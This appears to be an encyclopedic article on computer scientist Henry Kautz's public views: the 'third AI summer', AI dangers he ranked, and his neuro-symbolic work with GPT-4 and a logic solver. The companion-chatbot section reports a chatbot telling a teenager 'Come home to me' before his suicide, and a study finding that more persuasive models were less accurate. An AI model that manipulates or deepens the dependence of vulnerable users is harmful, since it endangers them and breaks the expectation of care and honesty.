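# Henry Kautz's public views on the direction and risks of AI

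## Kautz's career and his forecast that AI would not face a third winter

Henry Kautz (born 1956) is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, from 2010 to 2012. From 2018 to 2022 he directed the division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that funds university research in AI. Since 2020 he has also argued publicly about how AI is changing society. Much of what he says starts from his forecast that the present AI boom probably will not end in a long slump, as the two earlier booms did.

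Kautz came to AI through a mathematics degree and a year of writing plays at Johns Hopkins. His 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester was about plan recognition, which means working out what a person is trying to do from their actions. In one of its diagrams, "make spaghetti marinara" is a type of "make pasta dish", which is a type of "prepare meal". Given that someone is boiling noodles, a program can search such a hierarchy for the meals that would explain it.

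Kautz next went to AT&T Bell Laboratories, where he worked on satisfiability. A satisfiability solver takes a formula made of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Three hundred statements allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a solver must search selectively. In 1992, Kautz and Bart Selman showed how to turn a planning problem into such a formula, and in 1993 they published a method that starts from a guess and improves it by small changes. Kautz still believes that exact logical search can do things no other method can.

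The other half of his research involves inferring things about people from data. At the University of Washington after 2000, he led a project on systems that prompt and guide people with cognitive impairments, which required learning a person's habits from sensor readings. Back at Rochester, he turned to social media and search histories. His curriculum vitae lists a system that traced food poisoning through social media posts, a 2019 study that detected low self-esteem in young people from their web searches, and a 2020 study that looked for depression in Google and YouTube logs. He meant all this work for public health, but he also learned from it first-hand how much a stranger can infer from a phone, which influenced his later warnings about surveillance.

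At NSF he managed a budget of $230 million and a staff of 36. He also led the National AI Research Institutes, a programme of research centres at about $20 million each, whose partners included Google, Amazon, IBM and Intel. He co-edited the 2019 update of the federal government's strategic plan for AI research. He later interviewed 50 researchers during a year advising on how to fund AI for science. He then moved to Virginia in 2024 and is now co-director of AI research at the University of Virginia.

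### What he has said in public

The record of Kautz's views on AI and society is small. In date order it runs as follows.

- In February 2020 he gave a prize lecture to the AAAI conference in New York. In the abstract, Kautz (2020), in *The Third AI Summer*, wrote that the stakes were "incalculably higher than in the past", because AI now worked well enough for people to use it against human freedom and dignity.
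- In 2021, while still at NSF, he gave a version of the talk at a summer school in Taipei. The slides, Kautz (2021), in *The Third AI Summer*, set out dates, causes and examples in note form.
- He finished a long article under the same title in August 2021, and *AI Magazine* published it in spring 2022. This is the fullest statement of his views. It predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and Kautz wrote it as his own opinion and not as NSF's.
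- A short paper, "Tools Are All You Need", carries the date 5 August 2024. Nerode and Liu (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, printed it in the proceedings of a workshop in Dallas on logic programming.
- A set of slides from 2025 replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field.
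- In July 2026 he sat on a video panel about factuality and trustworthiness with Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM. The panel grew out of a report on the future of AI research that AAAI published in March 2025, and Rossi, Bessiere and colleagues (2025) name Kautz among its contributors. The summary by Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, gives the topics without assigning any view to any one panellist.

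So the forecast about winter comes from one article and the talks around it, all of them at least five years old.

### Two summers and two winters

Kautz calls a period of enthusiasm and investment an AI summer. In an AI winter, commercial activity collapses and funders cut research money.

His history covers two traditions, symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI reasons with explicit statements, rules and search. A symbolic medical program might hold several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has this finding and that one, suspect this infection", and a person can read every one of them. A neural network is a program of many adjustable numerical connections that learns from examples rather than from rules people write. The program makes a guess about an example, and a training procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts each connection in the direction that would have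 reduced it. After enough examples the network gets most of them right, but a person who inspects it will find only numbers.

Kautz mocks what he calls the "cartoon history" of AI, in which symbolic methods dominated until neural networks replaced them. Both traditions date from the first AI summer, which he places between 1948 and 1966. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described an artificial neuron in 1943, and by 1958 Frank Rosenblatt had a single-layer network that could learn. In the same period, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that proved mathematical theorems. Kautz subtitles the period "Irrational Exuberance". In the 2024 paper, he quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer.

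The first winter ran from 1967 to 1977. Researchers had promised machine translation and autonomous tanks but delivered neither, and practical speech recognition failed too. The US military's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding, partly out of disappointment and partly because the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required it to stop paying for basic research with no military aim. In Britain, the Lighthill report of 1973 argued that AI worked only in toy worlds and would never cope with the explosion of possibilities in the real world. Kautz's slides describe the result as the "complete dismantling" of British AI research.

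The second summer, from 1978 to 1987, was the era of expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. Kautz's example is MYCIN, which diagnosed infections. The programs were expensive to build and more expensive to keep up to date, and doctors did not trust them. The market for the special workstations that ran them collapsed, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build logic-programming hardware, failed. Kautz dates the winter that followed from 1988 to 2011.

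Kautz says the third AI summer began in 2012 with deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, and later layers combine them into parts and whole objects. Colelough and Regli (2025), in a review of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, also place the field in a third AI summer and stress the setbacks that followed the earlier summers.

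### Why winter might not return

Kautz expects this time to be different because AI already works well enough for many tasks that people will pay for, a point he makes on a slide headed "It Just Works." Disappointment over AI's grander promises would therefore not bring down the whole industry. In the slides he says that winter "might not" return, and in the article he goes a little further and calls a third winter unlikely.

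One of Kautz's two explanations for why deep learning works, even though the programs are so unlike people, is that neural networks may have hit on general principles of intelligence that can take very different forms. His example is the octopus, which lives about three years, may eat its mate and leaves 70,000 offspring. He asks whether such a creature could ever understand you, then notes that its brain is still more like a human one than any deep learning system is. The comparison makes it easy to believe that a capable mind could be completely alien, but it is much weaker evidence that a neural network has one. On the same slide, Kautz describes what deep learning produces as a simulacrum of human intelligence.

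Another possibility Kautz raises is that the world is more predictable than anyone had supposed, and true intelligence is often unnecessary. His example is GPT-2, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) that OpenAI announced in 2019. Given an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a paragraph about a Dr Pérez, the animals' dialect and their possible origins in Argentina. Kautz finds this "truly unreasonable", because nobody would have expected "statistical monkeys at typewriters" to write coherent prose. If prediction alone can produce such prose, much of the other work that seems to need understanding may not need it.

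A strength of the forecast is that it holds under both explanations, though they differ on how far the technology can go. If networks merely exploit regularities, they should stall where the world is not regular, and investors who had paid for more would be disappointed. By 2024 Kautz had moved much closer to the idea of general principles. In "Tools Are All You Need" he writes that GPT-4 "woke up" in 2023, and proposes that research on how language models achieve intelligence would reveal universal truths about intelligence.

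Kautz's own history of AI weakens this argument. Expert systems also worked, within their limits, but they failed because they cost too much to maintain and their intended users would not rely on them. A useful technology can still go through a winter if it costs more than it brings in. The length of the current summer, the third, does not settle the question yet either, because the first lasted 18 years and the third will not have outlasted it until after 2030.

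### The forecast and the market

Kautz's definition covers both commerce and research funding, which are worth testing separately because the two winters he describes had different kinds of causes. Nearly all the causes he lists for the first are government decisions, while most of those he lists for the second are commercial failures.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026) that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, which left it about 12% below its October record. The main index of chip makers fell further, dropping by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

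That is a fall in what investors will pay for AI companies. In the late 1980s customers stopped buying the machines. Nothing like that has happened this time, so Kautz is right so far on the commercial half of the definition. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, when professional-grade forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The products have also kept improving. The evaluation group METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models now.

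Debt could still prove Kautz's forecast wrong. Reuters (November 2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year. Firms that borrow in expectation of very fast growth can fail if growth is fast but below what they expected. Kautz's argument is about whether the technology works, so it does not address this risk.

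### The forecast and public money

Kautz's forecast came closer to failing on government funding. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. If Congress had agreed, American university science, including AI research, would have faced its worst funding decline in living memory.

But the administration wanted to spare AI. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, lists AI first among three "critical activities" prioritized in the request. NSF's table shows AI spending rising from $635.65 million in 2024 to $655.23 million in the 2026 request, about 3% before inflation. Because the request would have cut the agency's budget in half, AI's share would have grown from roughly 7% to more than 14%.

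Within the total, the plan would have shifted money from computer scientists' research on AI itself to the use of AI in other sciences. AI funding in the computing directorate, which contains the division Kautz used to run, would have fallen 17%, from $342.18 million to $284.54 million. Biology's AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million, and the geosciences' from about $2 million to $24 million.

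Congress rejected the larger cut. *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls the result a significant win for science. NSF received $8.75 billion, and Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* puts the reduction at 3.4%, with the account that funds research held flat. According to the American Institute of Physics, the bill also barred NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. That rule limits cuts to the computing directorate as a whole but does not stop it from spending a smaller share of its budget on AI, so the enacted law leaves open how much of the requested shift went ahead.

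Defence funding also matters here, because DARPA's cutbacks did much to cause the first winter. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, reports a rise of $4.9 billion, or 3%, in the Defense Department's research funding in 2026. Within that total, Physics Today reports a cut of about 4% to basic research, the kind of work that the Mansfield Amendment restricted in 1969.

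None of this amounts to a winter by Kautz's definition. The institutes programme he led is still growing, and NSF announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and a hub to coordinate them. In July 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still listed AI among the technologies in which the White House science office wants American leadership. Funders in the 1970s cut AI because it had disappointed them, whereas those in 2025 tried to keep AI while cutting nearly everything else. This is roughly what one would expect if Kautz is right that AI has become too useful to abandon. His argument is less reassuring for computer science departments, because a government can be enthusiastic about AI and still decide that it doesn't need to fund it at universities.

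## The dangers he named and those he dismissed, 2020 to 2022

If AI is too useful to abandon, people will also keep using it to do harm. Kautz devotes a whole part of his lecture and article, titled "AI for Bad", to this problem. He argues that the threats from AI are terrible, but that most efforts to restrain it aim at the wrong ones. He pairs three dangers in the news with three he thinks are worse. He worries less about face recognition than about programs that infer what people believe, less about fake news than about fake friends, and less about autonomous weapons than about robots that mine the seabed. He makes a separate claim about each danger in a pair, and he can be right about one and wrong about the other.

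### Face recognition

Face recognition software compares a picture of a face with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. Kautz thinks people exaggerate the danger. He counted one wrongful arrest and compared the software with eyewitnesses, who also pick out the wrong person. He added that phone apps already give away their owners' location with "no AI needed". His slide cited a 2019 New York Times investigation of a single dataset that tracked 12 million phones.

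His count was too low when he published it. Yu and Wessler's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* includes three men whom American police arrested after false matches between February 2019 and January 2020: Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, and Michael Oliver and Robert Williams in Detroit. Newspapers had reported all three cases by the end of 2020, about eight months before Kautz finished his article. The full list, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), now has 14 names, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 in June.

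That is still very few for a country whose police make millions of arrests a year, but it is a minimum, because police do not always admit to using the software. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland when a false match linked her to bank fraud there. According to Yu and Wessler, the Maryland police hid their reliance on the match from the court that issued the warrants, and she spent six months in jail.

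A worse problem with the comparison to eyewitnesses is that police use the software and eyewitnesses together. When the software picks the wrong person, that person tends to look like the suspect. If police then put that person's photograph in a line-up with strangers who look less like the suspect, the witness will probably choose the lookalike, and one error will look like two independent pieces of evidence. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In the Florida case, a restaurant employee picked out Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, although another employee had said the suspect was a regular customer.

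Courts and legislators have started to respond. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers a ruling in Kentucky, a state missing from the ACLU's June tally. The judge held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports a similar suit, filed in September by a woman who spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota wrongly identified her. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions ban their police from using the technology. The efforts that Kautz thought misdirected therefore do target a real harm, though it has been fairly small so far, and a detective could often prevent it by checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

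### Inferring what people believe

Kautz sees the greater threat in programs that predict people's moods, beliefs and intentions from what they do online and where they go. He has unusual authority on this subject because he helped build the early versions.

*Extracting Places and Activities from GPS Traces Using Hierarchical Conditional Random Fields* (Liao, Fox and Kautz, 2007) describes a program that labelled activities and places in the GPS traces of four people, each recorded for about a week. The program cut each trace into patches about ten metres across and assigned each patch a likely activity, based on information such as the time of day and the length of the stay. It then grouped the important activities into places, assigned each place a likely type, and used those types to correct the activities, repeating the process until nothing changed. For example, someone who stays put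 from ten at night until eight in the morning is probably asleep, so the place is probably home. The team trained the program on three people and tested it on the fourth. It correctly labelled 111 of 129 activities (86%) and 90.6% of places, with no mistakes about anyone's home or workplace. Analysing a week of data took about a minute on an ordinary desktop computer.

Five years later, Sadilek, Kautz and Bigham showed in *Finding Your Friends and Following Them to Where You Are* that people who hide their location can still be located through their friends. They collected a month of public Twitter posts from New York and Los Angeles and kept the 11,380 users who had attached a GPS position to more than 100 posts. Their program treated each person's friends as imprecise sensors and worked out where the person was, in 20-minute intervals, with up to 84% accuracy. Turning off location sharing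 therefore gives little protection unless your friends do the same.

The program could also work out who was friends with whom, but Kautz's 2022 summary attributes this more to location than the paper does. Sadilek and colleagues found that location alone is "generally a poor predictor of friendship", since strangers may ride the same commuter train every day and close friends may live in different cities. The program succeeded by combining location with the wording of posts and the pattern of other friendships. The users were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of those in the sample shared their position often enough to qualify.

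These studies infer habits and friendships. Inferring political beliefs is a further step, and a difficult one if the beliefs are rare. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 dissidents, and a program classifies 95% of dissidents and 95% of everyone else correctly. It will find 950 of the dissidents but also flag 49,950 other people, who will make up about 98% of its list.

This matters because Kautz's argument depends on precision. He says that totalitarian states are inefficient when they persecute an entire population group, because doing so is expensive, radicalises the victims and brings international pressure. AI would let them pick out "wrong-thinkers" one at a time. His example is a re-education camp in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. But Xinjiang suggests a different danger, that a government willing to lock up innocent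 people can use a very inaccurate program. *China Cables* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019) published a leaked bulletin about a police data platform that had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them for "education and training", so the predictions supplied names for mass detention rather than making it unnecessary.

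Kautz's other historical example is the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which he says employed 2% of East Berlin's population full-time. He argues that surveillance used to need an enormous staff and that AI removes that need. The 2% figure is too high for the country as a whole. The Stasi archive, BStU, gives just over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators in 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the population at 16 million, so about 0.6% were on the staff, or 1.75% with informers included. The book that Kautz cites, by John Koehler, has similar ratios. Kirkus Reviews' *STASI* quotes it as giving one officer for every 166 people, or one officer or regular informer for every 66. The Stasi had its headquarters in East Berlin, so its share of the population there must have been higher. The national figures don't show whether it reached 2%, but his argument about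 staffing works with any of these numbers.

He also claims that AI could let totalitarian states last indefinitely. East Germany is weak evidence for that. As Kirkus Reviews points out, the Stasi could neither prevent the state's fall nor predict it. The regime already had more information about its citizens than it could use. In 1989 it was nearly bankrupt, it lost Moscow's military backing, and Hungary opened a border through which East Germans could leave. Better surveillance would not have solved any of these problems. Kautz has a good case that AI makes repression cheaper, but his argument that it could make repression permanent is much weaker.

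### Fake news

Kautz answers the worry about machine-written propaganda with a lecture slide titled "But Fake News is Old News". He argues that people could always write lies, so a program that writes them adds no new problem. The obvious objection is that AI makes lies much easier to produce, and that it can now also make convincing video of a real person, which was hard when he gave the lecture.

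Campaigns have taken it up. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) reported that spending on such ads in the American midterm elections was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. Some uses were harmless, such as generated images in place of stock footage, but one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) reported that more than 70% of the 220 videos researchers had found by mid-October did not disclose the use of AI. Spending reflects what campaigns believe will work, but these figures don't show that the ads changed anyone's vote.

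The evidence on foreign propaganda gives Kautz more support. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes a Russian group that used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, a few of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. But the group also ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, a method that predates computers. Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, while their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice. Writing was already easy, but the operators still had to get someone to trust the source.

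Conversation may be a way around that. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversations changed people's views much more than a written message did, and the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So Kautz was probably right that written articles were the wrong thing to fear, and the greater persuasiveness of conversation leads directly to the danger he named instead.

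### Fake friends

Kautz calls AI companions, chatbots that companies offer as friends or partners, an "existential threat to society". He means that a society could lose the ability to form friendships, whereas "existential" in debates about AI usually refers to human extinction. He points to the film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

Kautz argued that many people are lonely and will be drawn to a program that acts as a friend. Its maker can profit from advertising, so it has a reason to hold their attention for as long as possible. Children who grow up with such a friend never learn how to have a real one, and they become lonely adults who need the product even more. This was the most farsighted of his warnings, and he made it before ChatGPT existed. By 2025, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and 52% used one at least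 a few times a month, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported by UT Austin.

However, using a companion chatbot a few times a month is very different from giving up on people. In the same survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with real friends than with the chatbots.

There is also good evidence that companions comfort people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found in experiments that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. A week-long study of users found the effect again. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, adds that companions may help people who have no access to mental health treatment or who want to discuss something sensitive without being judged, but she warns that an addictive product can undermine human relationships.

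A longer experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had less encouraging results. It followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

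These findings are consistent with Kautz's argument, which depends on the comfort being real. A companion that didn't make people feel better would not keep them away from anyone. His argument depends most on its claim about childhood, but both experiments studied adults over days or weeks. To test that claim, researchers would have to follow children for years and compare heavy users with similar children who use companions less. At an event on companion bots, an education researcher argued that there is reason for concern because children learn through trusting relationships with teachers and classmates and have to be able to take feedback (Brookings, 2026). That makes Kautz's fear plausible, though it is still a prediction.

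The worst outcomes so far have been of a kind Kautz did not emphasise. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. In *Summary of The SAFE CHAT Act*, Lawrence and Morell (2025), who are campaigning for a law to protect minors, quote the message "Come home to me", which the chatbot sent him minutes before his death. His mother sued, and other families followed.

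Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). In December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bankruptcy shows that liability for harm can be a heavy burden on a business that Kautz assumed would be profitable, though one case does not show that AI companions cannot make money. The sale of users' chats also connects his two main warnings, because he had worried about programs that guess people's moods and beliefs from their movements, and people tell companions these things directly. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to that sale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). The company says that accounts and data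 belonging to under-18s will not go to the buyer, but that other users' data will.

### His proposal to ban companions for children

In 2025, in his slides responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, Kautz proposed a ban on commercial AI companions for children. He also doubted that disclosing that the companion is a machine would be enough. California chose disclosure, and since January 2026 has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. Kautz's doubt seems right, because someone who downloads an app to have an artificial friend already knows it is artificial and gets attached anyway.

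Other politicians want to go further than he does. Minnesota considered a bill to ban minors from using chatbots for recreation, and Reason (2025) noted reports that Senator Josh Hawley was drafting a federal ban on AI companions for minors. *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that such bans remove the benefits along with the risks, require everyone to prove their age online, and fail when children use their parents' details or disguise their location.

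Kautz's version avoids some of this because it applies to what companies make, not what children do. A regulator can stop a firm from selling a talking toy without checking anybody's age. But his version leaves a large gap. Character.AI was a general product that teenagers also used, so a ban on companions made for children might not have covered the one Setzer talked to.

Two other approaches would cover it. Knox (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, looks for the traits that cause harm while accepting that companions might benefit people substantially. A law could forbid such traits in any product. Gaia Bernstein, whose policy brief was the subject of the Brookings event, proposes a public health framework that ranges from bans to recalls. A recall would suit a product whose dangers appear only after millions of people have started using it, but it would depend on whether the law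 should treat a companion as a consumer product, an online platform, a medical tool or something more like a relationship. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes that question as unsettled.

### Autonomous weapons and seabed mining

Kautz argues that ethical use of military AI does not depend on whether a human must approve each attack, the subject of much of the debate about autonomous weapons. He cites Larry Lewis, who advised President Obama's State Department on protecting civilians and wrote in 2020 that AI may make war less risky for them.

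The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Drones have become one of its main weapons since 2022, and most still have a human pilot who watches the target on video. Human control has not guaranteed restraint. In May 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had hunted civilians down in the street, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. But the war is also a reason to think that Kautz underrated autonomous weapons. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, so both sides have added software that can finish an attack without it, and as jamming improves, more autonomy becomes attractive.

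Autonomous weapons also matter to his own fear of permanent dictatorship, because a regime that had them would not have to depend on people who might refuse to shoot. In October 1989 the East German security forces in Leipzig had the means to shoot at the demonstrators but did not.

Kautz thinks everyone has neglected the danger of robotic mining of the deep seabed, which he describes as environmental war. The targets include potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt and manganese on the Pacific floor, more than four kilometres down. The lumps took millions of years to form, and a machine that collects them also strips away the sediment animals live in. The threat has grown since he wrote. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for mining in international waters, without waiting for the international body that regulates it, and The Metals Company applied for a permit within days.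 In January 2026 the US ocean agency simplified the application process.

AI has had little to do with seabed mining. When The Metals Company tested its equipment in 2022, a crew on a ship steered the vehicle, which was attached to a cable. Metal prices and the law have held the industry back more than a lack of intelligent robots has. Kautz also notes that AI is "a big part of the defense of oceans". He was right to see seabed mining as a serious environmental danger, but it is a poor example of a danger from AI.

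## Neuro-symbolic AI as a route to trustworthy systems, 2020 to 2026

The dangers Kautz named come from people who use AI to do harm or sell it carelessly, but AI also does harm when it is wrong. Kautz's preferred way to improve it is neuro-symbolic AI, meaning any system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In his 2022 article, he argues for this approach mainly on the grounds that a neural network that can use exact logical search could solve problems it cannot solve alone. Other supporters often argue instead that such systems are easier to explain and trust.

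Trust became prominent only in 2024, when Kautz spoke at the workshop in Dallas, and even there it was mostly the organisers who raised it. In their preface, Nerode and Liu worry that large neural networks may produce outputs that are not "reliable, explainable, or aligned with intended uses". Kautz joined a panel on that subject, but his own paper is about getting correct answers. His closest remark to the organisers' theme is that practical use of language models "demands that they reason correctly".

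### Six designs

In the third part of his 2020 lecture, on the future of AI, Kautz classified the ways to combine neural and symbolic AI. He listed five in the lecture and six in the later article, using square brackets to show which part works inside the other. Other researchers have used his classification to sort the field's papers, so his name often appears beside claims about explainability that are theirs rather than his.

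- symbolic Neuro symbolic: words go in, a neural network processes them as numbers, and words come out. Language models work this way.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program is in charge and calls a neural network for help. The Go program AlphaGo searched through possible moves and used networks to judge positions.
- Neuro | Symbolic: a neural network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and a separate program reasons about them.
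- Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: a symbolic program produces examples, such as solved equations, and a neural network learns from them.
- Neuro_{Symbolic}: engineers build logical rules into the structure of the network.
- Neuro[Symbolic]: a neural network is in charge and calls a symbolic reasoner.

Kautz favours the last, Neuro[Symbolic]. He takes the idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, automatic thinking (System 1), such as recognising a face, from slow, step-by-step thinking (System 2), such as long multiplication. The network is System 1 and handles everything by default. When part of a task needs careful reasoning, the network writes that part out in symbols and passes it to a solver, which is System 2, then reads the result and carries on. AlphaGo's programmers decided in advance when the program would use its networks, whereas here the network has to recognise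 when a problem needs logic. This is harder, but it lets one system deal with many kinds of problem.

The solver already works, so only the network has to learn. This answers the objection that nobody can train the solver by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's connections. Gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects, but a solver's verdict flips straight from "possible" to "impossible". In 2024, Kautz taught GPT-4 to use a solver through written instructions alone.

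Another objection is that nothing in the brain looks like a logic solver. Kautz doesn't think an intelligent machine has to resemble us. He writes that a language model that makes errors no human would make merely lacks human intelligence. He also sees no good reason to ignore two thousand years of work on formal languages, and thinks rebuilding a theorem prover inside a neural network would be "computationally perverse".

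### The three-house puzzle

In *Tools Are All You Need*, Kautz (2024) tried the design on a small logic puzzle. Houses A, B and C stand in a row. Alice, Bob and Charles own one each, and each house has a different pet: a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice has the cat, the dog and the cat are not neighbours, and Charles lives to the right of Alice.

GPT-4 produced a correct arrangement while working through this step by step, but then discarded it for an incorrect one with the dog in A and the cat in B, right next to each other.

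Kautz then gave GPT-4 a satisfiability solver, the kind of program he had worked on at Bell Labs. He instructed GPT-4 to write any logic problem as a formula inside a special command. A small program detected the command, passed the formula to an off-the-shelf solver called Kissat, and returned the result to GPT-4. For the puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 33 conditions on 18 true-or-false statements, such as "the owner of house A is Alice". The solver found values that met all the conditions, and GPT-4 correctly translated the result into English: Alice and the cat in A, Charles and the bird in B, Bob and the dog in C.

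Kautz says that GPT-4 translated the puzzle "perfectly", but the translation involves an unstated choice about what "to the right" means. The cat and the dog are not neighbours, so they must be at the two ends, with the bird in B. Alice lives with the cat and has someone to her right, so she can't be in C. That puts Alice and the cat in A and the dog in C. If "to the right" means next door, Charles must be in B. If it means anywhere to the right, he could also be in C, and the puzzle has two solutions.

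| House | Pet | Owner, first solution | Owner, second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | Alice | Alice |
| B | Bird | Charles | Bob |
| C | Dog | Bob | Charles |

GPT-4's formula uses the wider reading. One of its conditions is that if Alice owns A, then Charles owns B or C. Both solutions therefore satisfy the formula, and the solver stopped after finding one because Kautz's set-up requires only one. The output doesn't show that another exists. To check, someone would have to add a condition that rules out the first solution and run the solver again.

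If the puzzle's writer meant "next door" by "to the right", GPT-4 got the right answer by luck. The solver could just as well have put Charles in C without making a mistake, since its guarantee covers only the formula. GPT-4 then checked the answer against the clues, but it read "to the right" the same way, so the check could not expose the ambiguity.

Kautz himself reports two worse mistranslations. The first was in a puzzle about four ambassadors, where the solver had to assume that no two shared a speciality or other property. GPT-4 left out that assumption, so its formula allowed arrangements the puzzle's author would have ruled out. Kautz fixed this by explaining the unstated assumptions in such puzzles.

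In the second, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Nobody knows whether Anne is married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. GPT-4 added the conclusion to the conditions and used the solver to check whether they could all be true together, which tests only whether the conclusion is possible. To test whether it must be true, you add its opposite and see whether the solver finds a contradiction. GPT-4 did this after Kautz explained the method.

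The faulty version would have led to the right answer here, since whatever must be true is also possible. But if someone asked in the same way whether Anne is married, the solver would find that possible too, and GPT-4 might answer yes.

Kautz caught these errors because he knows how to write such formulas. Someone who could not read them would have seen only a confident answer backed by a logic solver. He proposes that researchers write instructions for many kinds of reasoning problem, including the assumptions each kind leaves unstated. This should reduce mistranslations, but the solver still cannot detect those that remain.

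### Are tools enough?

Kautz makes a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. In the abstract of his workshop talk, he says reasoning tools are enough for a "base-level integration" of Type I and Type II reasoning, his later names for System 1 and System 2. His puzzles support the weaker version, at least as a demonstration. In the paper, he says a language model with reasoning tools is enough for "true artificial intelligence", and that he means the title literally.

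For the stronger claim, Kautz defines intelligence as Type I thinking, Type II thinking and consciousness. Language models do Type I thinking, and tools supply Type II. He argues that models may be conscious because they can reflect on their own reasoning, though he grants that sceptics will say the models are only pretending. This is the weakest step, but the case for trustworthy systems doesn't depend on it, because a system can be reliable without being conscious, as a calculator is.

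Other supporters of neuro-symbolic AI are less satisfied with today's models than Kautz is. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that making models bigger is not enough, and point to persistent trouble with reliable reasoning. Kautz also calls the models' reasoning erratic, but he thinks the missing part already exists and only needs to be connected.

Larger tests confirm that a solver can greatly improve accuracy, and that the size of the improvement depends on the translation. *Logic.py* (2025) describes a special language in which a model can express puzzles of this type for a solver. Using this language raised accuracy from 24.9% to 91.4%. An earlier system, which used several cooperating programs and repeatedly refined the translation, had raised GPT-4's accuracy from 23.7% to 55.3% on 114 puzzles. The two tests used different puzzles, so their results are only roughly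 comparable.

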